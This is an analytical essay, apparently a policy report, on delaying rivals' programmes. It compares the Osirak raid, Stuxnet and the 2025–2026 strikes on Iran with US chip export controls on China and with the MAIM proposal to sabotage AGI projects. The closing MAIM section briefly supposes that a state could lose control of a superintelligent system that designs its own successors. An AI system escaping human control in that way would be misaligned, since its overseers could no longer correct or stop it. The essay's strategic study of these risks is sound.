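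People who think the raid worked reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's version of this argument the best argued. Tamsett holds that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, and that its engineers then failed to master enrichment. Ephraim Kam, an Israeli strategist quoted by Israel National News, thought that without the raid Iraq would probably have had a weapon before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Kenneth Pollack, a former American official, argued that the raid only set Saddam back, but just long enough for war, and then sanctions and inspections, to stop the programme before it could finish.

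Reiter objects that Tamsett assumes Osirak could have produced 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. Whether it used plutonium or enriched uranium, Iraq would also have faced other problems, such as shaping the explosives that set off a bomb and making a weapon small enough to deliver. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected Iraq to have enough enriched uranium for a first bomb after those were ready, in 1993 or 1994. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, likewise thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

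The evidence is therefore strong that Iraq tried much harder to build a bomb after the raid. It is much less certain whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or hastened it, because nobody knows when Saddam would otherwise have committed to building one. Pollack may be right that a short delay proved long enough, but Israel could not have known in 1981 that Iraq would provoke a war with the United States nine years later. If Saddam had stayed out of Kuwait, the same delay might have been worth little.

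### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, targeted the centrifuges at Natanz, then Iran's main enrichment plant. It changed their speed until some broke, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. In 2012 David Sanger reported in the New York Times that the United States and Israel had developed it together, though neither government has acknowledged this.

In December 2010 David Albright, a former weapons inspector, and two colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the worm might have destroyed about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges then installed. Estimates of the time lost varied much more. Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, while other experts doubted this because Iran's enrichment had recovered. In 2013 Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal that the worm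 had done little to slow enrichment, and might even have helped Iran by making its engineers more careful.

Iran could replace broken centrifuges and run the others better, so losing about a ninth of them did not mean losing a ninth of the output. Even a good count of the broken machines was therefore not enough to work out how long the delay would be. An attacker who destroyed a known number of a rival's AI chips would have the same difficulty estimating the delay.

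### Estimates after the strikes of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military leaders. The United States joined on 21 June, dropping its largest conventional bombs on the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and firing cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran stored some of its enriched uranium. President Donald Trump said the sites had been completely "obliterated".

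Within days, an early report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) contradicted this. Two people familiar with the report told Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) of the Associated Press that the DIA thought the strikes had set Iran back only a few months. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) gathers the estimates that followed. On 2 July the Pentagon put the setback at one to two years. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, expected Iran to need years to rebuild the three sites, while Israel's Atomic Energy Commission thought the attacks had set back Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons by many years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could resume enrichment within months.

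CIA director John Ratcliffe said publicly that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. He also reportedly shared the Israeli view, according to Mark Cancian and Chris Park of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research group. In *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, they argue that much of the confusion came from people answering different questions. Rebuilding a whole programme takes longer than making one weapon from what is left of it.

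| Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Grossi (IAEA) | A matter of months | Time to resume some enrichment |
| DIA, early report | A few months | Setback to the nuclear programme |
| Pentagon, 2 July | One to two years | Setback to the nuclear programme |
| Gabbard and Ratcliffe | Years | Time to rebuild damaged facilities |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Many years | Setback to Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons |
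| US intelligence, summer 2025 | Nine months to a year | Time to produce the uranium and build a bomb |

Several of these estimates are compatible, because Iran could have resumed enrichment within months and still needed years to restore everything it had lost. It had been running more than a hundred cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges, and Grossi meant that it might soon have a few of them spinning again.

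The last row comes from Slattery, Landay and Banco, who reported for Reuters in May 2026. Before the strikes, US agencies thought Iran could probably produce enough uranium for a bomb and build it in about three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would take nine months to a year, so by their estimates the attack added about six months. Israel's estimate of many years was also about weapons, so the two allies really did disagree.

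CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* traces much of the disagreement to Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which exceeded 400 kg before the war. It estimates breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for one weapon (about 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%). Breakout time doesn't include turning the material into a bomb. If Iran could still reach its stock, it might need six weeks to install new centrifuges and another 5 to 10 days to enrich enough for one weapon, so the paper puts the total at roughly one to three months. If the stock was destroyed or buried, as Israel believed, Iran would have to start from uranium enriched to a much lower level and would need at least 6 to 12 months.

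Israeli intelligence reportedly expected Iran to abandon the bombed sites and move elsewhere, while American analysts expected it to return and repair them. Officials who described the DIA's findings to CNN thought the centrifuges were largely intact, but Grossi considered it extremely unlikely that any had survived at the three sites.

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said the strikes had failed to achieve anything significant. This is poor evidence of what he believed, since a leader who has just lost major facilities has reason to deny the damage. He also didn't say how long the strikes had delayed the programme, so his statement can't be compared with the estimates in the table.

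### What had become clear by late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly because Trump wanted to stop it from getting a bomb. Two months later, the US still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build one. Slattery and colleagues explain that the Americans had mostly attacked conventional military targets, although Israel had hit several important nuclear facilities. Iran was also thought to have kept its enriched uranium, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach. Iran might still need longer than the US estimated. Albright pointed out that Israel had killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed".

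A truce in April did not settle the conflict. In September Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reported an American assessment that Iran was determined to continue the war. By then Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site about 100 metres underground, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

By November 2026 inspectors had gone almost a year and a half without access to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Iran has still not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, and that the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency does not know exactly where Iran's newest declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan, is. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were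 due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency cannot tell whether the plant contains any nuclear material.

Experts still cannot say how long the delay was. In *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen 2026), the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai judges that the strikes delayed Iran significantly but that it has the resources to rebuild. His view is consistent with almost every estimate from the summer of 2025, except those that claimed the greatest success for the strikes.

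The absence of a known Iranian bomb doesn't show who was right either. On the American estimate, Iran would have finished one between March and June 2026 if it had started immediately after the June strikes. But the estimate covered only the time Iran would need once it decided to build a bomb, and that time could stay the same for as long as Iran didn't try. An attack that adds six months to the work may therefore postpone a bomb by years, or indefinitely if the target never starts.

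### Disagreement among the attackers

Israel and the United States fought on the same side and shared intelligence, but gave very different estimates of how much time they had gained. Before the strikes, Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, had thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days, while American analysts thought it would need at least three months to build a weapon it could deliver. As with the later estimates, the two countries differed partly because they were measuring different things.

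Political leaders widened the gap by claiming more than their own analysts would support. An attacker trying to slow a rival's AI might be tempted to do the same. It could privately assure the rival that a strike was limited while its president told voters that the rival's programme was finished. The rival would know its own losses better than those voters did, but it might reasonably take the president's claim as evidence that the attacker had meant to end the programme, and expect another strike.

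An attacking government can have more than one estimate of a delay. The target may see several and have to guess which will guide the next decision.

### When a strike makes the target hurry

Iraq shows that an attack can turn a vague ambition into an urgent project. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests that the effect depends on how advanced the programme is. A country with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding isn't worthwhile, and Cancian and Park note that Syria never rebuilt the reactor Israel bombed in 2007. But an attack may push a country that can already make fissile material, and has not decided to build a bomb, into building one, and in 2011 the brief gave Iran as the example.

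Some of what has happened since fits that prediction. Within days of the first Israeli strikes in 2025, Iran's parliament voted to stop cooperating with the IAEA. In July 2026, Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* reported that American agencies believed Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, wanted a warhead that could fit on a long-range missile. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* reported that they also thought he was more interested in having a nuclear weapon than his father and predecessor, Ali Khamenei, had been. But the change of leader and the wider war make it hard to say how much of this is due to the strikes on nuclear sites. Greater interest in a bomb also doesn't necessarily mean Iran will get one sooner.

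Whether greater urgency can outweigh the damage from a strike depends partly on how far the programme is from its goal. Suppose a strike stops work for six months. A programme that was a year from its goal would then have to double its pace to finish on the original date. One that was twelve years away would need to go only about 4% faster.

A strike is more likely to backfire when the goal is distant, which is a serious problem for an attacker that thinks AGI is far off. Such an attacker might consider a six-month delay minor and not notice that the strike had given a complacent rival a reason to spend far more on AI for the next decade. A target that already expects AGI next year has less room to respond this way, because it is probably working close to its limit and most new data centres would open too late to help.

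### Retaliation and the months lost

Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and Iraq did not strike back. It was already at war with Iran and in a poor position to fight another enemy. Stuxnet may have delayed Iran's nuclear programme by up to two years, on the highest estimate, and Iran did not respond with military force. Both countries put their effort into recovering and protecting what they had.

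In June 2025 Iran began firing missiles and drones at Israel within hours of the first Israeli attack and continued for most of the 12 days. After the American strikes, it launched missiles at Al-Udeid, a US air base in Qatar, but warned Washington beforehand. Davenport interprets the warning as a sign that Iran wanted to avoid further escalation. Israel had done most of the damage, so Iran's stronger response to Israel may partly reflect how much time it lost to each country's attacks. But Iran also had other reasons for restraint towards the United States, which could have hurt it far more than Israel alone could.

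The 2026 war is stronger evidence. By May, that year's attacks had not changed the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb, but Iran had cut off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, blocking about 20% of the world's oil supplies and causing a global energy crisis. Iran was responding to attacks on its leaders and armed forces, and the months its nuclear programme had lost were a small part of what was at stake.

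A government therefore could not predict the response to a strike on AI from the target's timeline alone. Short timelines would give the target a strong motive to retaliate, but its response would also depend on how many people the strike had killed, what weapons the target had, whether it was already fighting someone else and how much more damage the attacker could do. The target might retaliate only mildly for a loss it considered enormous if it thought that was the best way to keep its remaining data centres.

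### Where the comparison with AI fails

People who disagreed about whether Iran had enough enriched uranium for a bomb could still agree that a bomb took roughly 25 kg at 90% enrichment. AGI has no such threshold. One government might think its rival had reached AGI when a model could do most office work, while another waited for a model that could run a research laboratory alone. They could agree on everything the rival's systems could do and still disagree about how many months a strike had delayed the rival.

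AI has no equivalent of the IAEA either. Before June 2025 inspectors had measured Iran's enriched uranium, so both allies could start from a figure of about 400 kg. No international body counts the chips in American and Chinese data centres or checks what they are training. Outsiders can test the models that companies release, but those tests reveal little about unreleased systems. If governments agreed to AI inspections, Iran's example suggests that a strike could end them just when both sides most needed to know what had survived.

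A country can also lose its uranium under a collapsed tunnel, whereas an AI programme with backup copies of its model weights elsewhere can keep its model even if the building is destroyed. Chips are more like centrifuges in that a strike can destroy them, though a country with many commercial data centres has spare chips even if it never planned for an attack.

Iran could stop short of a bomb for years, and American analysts estimated how long it would need to build one if it chose to. Leading AI companies are already constantly trying to build more capable systems, for commercial as well as national reasons, so a setback to their work is more likely to delay those systems than a setback to Iran's programme is to delay a bomb.

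Being first also mattered less in the nuclear cases. Israel and the United States mainly wanted Iraq and Iran not to have a bomb, and were not racing them to build a first one. A six-month delay was useful if something happened in the meantime, such as a new agreement or a change of regime. A government that delays a rival's AI can use the same six months to advance its own programme, so the target has to worry about both the delay and the other side's progress.

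Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both have them, so the restraint that Iraq and Iran sometimes showed is weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond to a strike on its largest data centres.

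## American chip export controls as seen in Washington and Beijing

A government can slow a rival's AI programme without a military strike by denying it chips. The United States has tried to do this to China since October 2022 through export controls, which are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad. The delay from a strike usually shrinks as the target rebuilds, whereas export controls that slow the growth of a country's computing power cause a delay that lengthens with every year they stay in force.

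### What the controls restrict

The Biden administration announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that they blocked American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. The controls also restricted the equipment for making such chips. Foreign suppliers could not legally fill the gap because nearly every advanced chip depends on American technology at some stage of its design or manufacture.

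Nvidia responded with chips that stayed within the limits. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei's January 2025 essay, describes how the rules then changed. The H100, one of Nvidia's best chips at the time, was never legal to sell in China. The weaker H800 was legal until Washington banned it in October 2023. The H20, which is less efficient for training models than for running them, was still on sale when Amodei wrote.

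That same month the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and put controls on some model weights. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client guide.

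In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on sales to China itself. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, had presumed it would refuse any application to sell the Nvidia H200 there. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that the bureau would now judge each application separately. The seller must show that the sale won't reduce the chip supply to American customers and that the buyer screens its own customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the bureau still presumes it will refuse applications to send the same chips to China from a third country.

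Ten months later the administration tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries, which was legal because the controls covered the sale of hardware but not remote access to it. Investigators also suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Associated Press, 2026).

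Under the new rule, in force since 19 November, exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than the computing power of roughly 760 H100s. The largest AI clusters, by comparison, have hundreds of thousands of chips. Data centres already exceeding that limit for Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company or is owned by one.

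Many lawmakers still consider the controls too weak. One Senate proposal would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. In *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, Klumpp and Hensing (2024) had recommended winning the allies' voluntary support instead, but thought this unlikely under Trump.

### Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead

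Three weeks before the first controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind them in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had previously taken a "sliding scale" approach, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies. He argued that this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

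Sullivan did not mention AGI in the speech. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the technologies that would matter most over the coming decade, and gave economic growth and new military and intelligence capabilities as reasons to stay ahead in them. A government can therefore want the largest possible lead without expecting AGI soon. But that aim has no natural end point, so it gives China no reason to expect that the controls will ever ease. China could have worked out when they might ease if Washington had instead wanted to stay two generations ahead.

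Sullivan also drew a lesson from the controls that the United States and its allies had put on Russia earlier that year. He said export controls could not only prevent harm but also hurt adversaries and weaken their armed forces over time.

The Trump administration gave a different reason when it allowed H200 sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this view, the lead is partly market share, which a company can lose by refusing to sell.

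### Why short timelines make a longer lead attractive

Amodei wrote the January 2025 essay after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released models that came close to the leading American ones at a lower cost. He argued that it still matters who has the most chips, because when training gets cheaper, developers spend the same amount or more to train a better model. He was responding to the view that the controls were pointless if Chinese engineers could build such models with limited chips.

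Amodei then forecast that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, about what DeepSeek reportedly had, but they could hardly hide a hundred billion dollars' worth. If the controls kept China from getting millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Those systems could help build better ones, so a temporary lead might become durable. If China did get the chips, Amodei thought it could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and might pull ahead.

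The argument for export controls depends heavily on when very powerful AI arrives, because controls hold a country back only until it can make good enough chips of its own. If very powerful AI is two years away, the controls have to work for two years, and Amodei did not expect Chinese chips to be competitive by then. If it is fifteen years away, China has time to build the chip industry it lacks.

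Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, applies the same reasoning to a slightly later date. The company expects transformative AI by 2028, and thinks that closing loopholes now might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. In its favourable scenario, China takes until 2029 or 2030 to match the systems that American companies release in 2028. Anthropic expects a government to be able to use some new military capabilities within weeks, so a one-year lead would leave plenty of time to benefit from them. The United States could also repair weaknesses in its software before China had AI that could find them. Finally, a company with a rival close behind may skip safety tests that it would have time to run with a year's lead.

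None of these benefits comes simply from being first. China is probably behind already, and the bell-curve model used earlier for a missile strike shows that a longer lead would add little to America's chance of being first. Suppose the United States is three months ahead and AGI is about a year away, with a spread of two months. Its chance of being first is then 93%, and extending the lead to twelve months adds only 7 percentage points. If AGI is about twelve years away, with a spread of 24 months, the same extension raises the chance from 55% to 69%, a gain of 14 points. A government that cared only about being first would therefore value the controls more if it had long timelines. People with short timelines want a longer lead because they expect so much to happen during it. Anthropic doubts that there is a finish line and describes a continuing contest for advantage.

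*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, questions both the assumption that the next two years will decide the competition and the change in the date from 2026 to 2028. The change is smaller than it looks, because Amodei's range included 2027 and Anthropic expects the technology to have arrived *by* 2028. Still, whenever the date slips, China gains time to make its own chips and the case for the controls gets weaker. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls because it competes with Chinese developers, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

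### How far behind China is

China is not far behind, judging by the scores of released models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated in early December that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap was longer in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

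Both figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they measure the gap between the two countries only indirectly. Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping more of their best models private, as Anthropic observes, and American laboratories have stronger unreleased models. Even so, the gap may have narrowed. In January 2025 Amodei thought DeepSeek's latest model was close to American ones that were 7 to 10 months older.

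The difference in computing power is much greater. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. As mentioned earlier, Parrack estimated the overall American advantage at about nine times.

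An advantage that large should produce a lead longer than three months. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold each year. At that rate, a country with a ninth of the computing power would need about 19 months to match an American model, which is within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for. This conversion is crude because it assumes that both countries devote the same share of their chips to their best model.

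Anthropic blames loopholes for the difference. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese developers also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Anthropic is right and officials enforce the November rule, the gap between released models should widen during 2027.

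Chinese engineers may also have learned to do more with fewer chips because chips are scarce. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be accelerating China's progress for this reason. In April 2026, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, gave Congress several examples, including DeepSeek's sparse attention. This technique reduces the computing power and memory that a model needs, and other Chinese laboratories have since adopted it. Anthropic replies that developers also need chips to discover such improvements.

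Whichever explanation is right, three months doesn't measure how long the controls have delayed China, because nobody can observe where Chinese AI would be now with free access to chips. The delay might be much longer than three months if China would otherwise have been ahead, or shorter if it would have been behind anyway. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories do name a shortage of chips as a chief constraint, according to Anthropic, and one at a large Chinese cloud company said supplying the controlled chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact.

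### How China describes the controls

Two Chinese ministries protested against the November rule, and neither mentioned AGI, a race or lost months. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. It threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests". Its statement appears in Chinese in 每经网's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026) and in English in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

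That is a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy, so it reveals little about what officials expect from AI. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was more specific, calling the controls economic coercion and complaining that the United States was suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

Chinese state media had made a similar complaint four years earlier. China Daily (2022) said that Washington had justified a previous chip ban as preventing military uses, but that Sullivan's remarks showed it "weaponizing tech before its application for any purpose". On this view, a policy of keeping the largest possible lead is a plan to keep China behind in every industry that needs advanced chips.

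Some commentary treats the dispute as one about AGI. An article on China-US Focus, a website based in Hong Kong, says a 2019 executive order reinforced an American strategy of leadership in AGI. But that order was about AI in general, and few officials in Washington were discussing AGI then. The article may use the term to mean any broadly useful AI, and the same ambiguity makes China's policy hard to interpret.

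### Whether Beijing is racing for AGI

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American research group, examines whether, and how much, China is pursuing AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, interprets the evidence through four lenses and concludes that China's approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not yet the guiding goal for Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be.

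The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, argues that Beijing's commitment to AGI is much stronger. It traces the goal to a 2018 Politburo meeting, where Xi Jinping presented frontier AI breakthroughs as a source of national power. Local AGI programmes began in 2020, and the national AI Plus plan followed in August 2025. The article interprets that plan as including targets linked to AGI. According to the article, China's leaders want both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption, and believe that each helps the other.

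American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* reads the same plan, AI Plus, as mainly about adoption. The plan aims for 70% integration of AI in six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and does not mention competition or the United States. The readings may differ partly because of translation. High Capacity, Chan's newsletter, points out that the Chinese term in the city of Beijing's measures to promote AGI sounded more like "general AI". The measures offered the usual support for computing, data, models and applications, and did not anticipate a radical transformation of society. The number of times the term appears in official documents is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

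Leaders of Chinese AI companies are more explicit about pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is among the many who discuss it openly, and the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu have called it their mission. Other researchers expect AGI to come from robots and other machines that learn by acting in the physical world. *China's Embodied AI* (Chang, Weber and Chou, 2025) documents state support for this approach, which also has obvious commercial uses. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese entrepreneur whose 2018 book likened AI to electricity, thought AGI was decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. According to *American Affairs*, the central government has probably not chosen between these views, and there are signs that party officials are taking superintelligence seriously.

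China's public priorities lean towards adoption. When Xi set out the country's AI strategy, he stressed integrating AI with industry and upgrading traditional manufacturing, according to remarks quoted in AEI's *China's AI Strategy*. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, pays companies 1 million yuan for making a model open source, but 5 million for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry.

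China's treatment of American chips is perhaps better evidence of when it expects AGI than anything its officials have written. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, reports that after Washington let Nvidia sell the H20, the Chinese government banned the chip and told companies to buy from Huawei. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful, but David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said China was rejecting that too, according to Roy (2026) in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. A government that expected AGI within two years would presumably have taken every good chip it could get, while one that expected to compete for decades might go without them now to give Huawei more customers.

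This evidence isn't conclusive either. Some experts thought the H20 ban was a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. If they were right, it worked. Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad until November, so refusing to import them was a smaller sacrifice than it might appear.

### Divided views in Washington

Some of the people behind the 2022 controls had thought about AGI for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers. Other senior officials became seriously concerned about AGI only after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a month after the controls began. The Biden administration later issued the AI Diffusion Rule partly to beat China to AGI, according to The Wire China.

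Under Trump, government departments have disagreed about how strict the controls should be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. BIS (2026) then stated in its press release for the November rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, although BIS is part of the Commerce Department.

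That press release has "super intelligence" in its title, but it uses the phrase for existing chips and servers that everyone else associates with AI. This is probably just a change of vocabulary rather than a sign that the administration has short timelines. The administration's actions suggest less urgency. It approved sales of the H200 in January and waited until November to restrict remote access, which would be odd if it thought two years would decide everything. It was also protecting a fragile trade truce with Beijing, and in May the two countries' leaders had agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI.

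The shortest timelines tend to come from AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted AGI within the next few years, and The Wire China notes that companies cite the threat of losing to China when they ask for energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. Opinions differ even within the laboratories, as shown by Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the United States as obsessed with the race to AGI, but its main evidence is that four American technology companies plan to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026. That private investment reflects the companies' hopes and doesn't show what the president or the Treasury believes. A Chinese analyst who relied on it would probably overestimate how soon Washington expects AGI.

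### Why the controls can look grave without AGI

If China's leaders expect AGI in twelve years, or never, they might dismiss a missile strike that set them back six months. They have less reason to dismiss the export controls, because the delay grows the longer the controls last. If the controls slowed Chinese AI to 80% of its normal pace, China would be 2.4 months behind its old trend after one year and 2.4 years behind after twelve.

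Those figures assume that China never replaces the missing chips. If Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers caught up after five years, the delay would stop growing at twelve months and might then shrink. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* points out that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant supply chain. Anthropic sees little evidence that they will soon succeed, and notes that Beijing's largest investments in chips began years before the controls.

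China would need advanced chips even if nobody ever built AGI. To reach 90% integration by 2030, its factories, hospitals and government offices would have to run AI models constantly, which takes computing power, as training does. The Jamestown Foundation adds that the party relies on spreading AI through the economy to sustain its political legitimacy. A chip shortage could therefore slow growth and weaken public support for China's leaders within a few years, whatever they think of AGI.

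Yet Beijing's ban on the H20 shows that it will accept a shortage by choice. It may object instead to dependence, because the controls showed that a foreign government could cut off a basic input to China's whole economy, and Sullivan's aim did not specify when Washington would stop. A government that plans over decades would take that seriously even if the controls had not yet delayed it.

The two governments might agree that the controls are serious but disagree about how long they will last. An American official with short timelines could regard them as an emergency measure for the next two years and expect Beijing to put up with them for that long. Chinese officials with long timelines would probably see them as permanent containment and look for lasting ways to hurt American industry in return. The American official might then take their anger as proof that China was racing for AGI,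 and tighten the controls again.

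## Proposals to sabotage a rival's AGI project

Export controls slow down a whole country's AI, but some strategists also want governments to be ready to sabotage a particular project before it gives a rival overwhelming power. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI.

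### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were more concerned with superintelligence than with AGI. They argued that a country with sole control of superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that no rival could resist, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. The country might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expected the country to keep control.

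In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and so design their own successors. In current research, AI only assists people. Hendrycks and Khoja don't want to use AGI as the trigger for sabotage because they consider the term too vague to show a rival what to avoid. Two governments could therefore agree on the date of AGI and still disagree about when sabotage was justified.

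A government would escalate its response in steps, beginning with espionage to learn what the rival was doing. It might then interfere covertly with training runs, and attack data centres openly only if that failed. Hendrycks and Khoja intend the early steps partly to show the rival that alarm is growing while there is still time to stop. They also want governments to discuss in advance which projects they would not tolerate.

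The proposers expect stability because frontier AI is hard to protect. Data centres are too large and give off too much heat to build underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all of this would fall behind its competitors. Each side would know that the other could sabotage its bid for dominance, so neither would attempt one. To preserve that balance, Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting projects so heavily that a rival would see it as an escalation. They hope that inspections will eventually supplement spying and sabotage.

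Under MAIM, a country threatens to sabotage a rival's AGI project before it is finished, whereas under nuclear deterrence it threatens to retaliate after an attack. In September 2025, three months after the American strikes on Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja compared this approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Officials never agreed whether the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months or many years, and the United States was bombing Iran again by the end of the following February. If Iran is the model, governments might have to repeat the sabotage and argue each time about how much delay the last attack had caused.

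### What both governments would have to believe

Suppose an American company is about to hand its research over to AI systems. For MAIM to deter it, Chinese officials must notice what the company is doing and recognise the danger early enough to intervene, and American officials must expect them to. If China does sabotage the project, American officials must also see the attack as a response to the project rather than as unprovoked aggression.

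Different timelines can disrupt this sequence at several points. If China's leaders think superintelligence is decades away, they may regard the project as ordinary commercial research and leave it alone. The threat that was supposed to restrain the company would then not exist. If American leaders have the longer timelines, they may let the company cross a line that they don't believe anyone takes seriously, and China's sabotage would take them completely by surprise.

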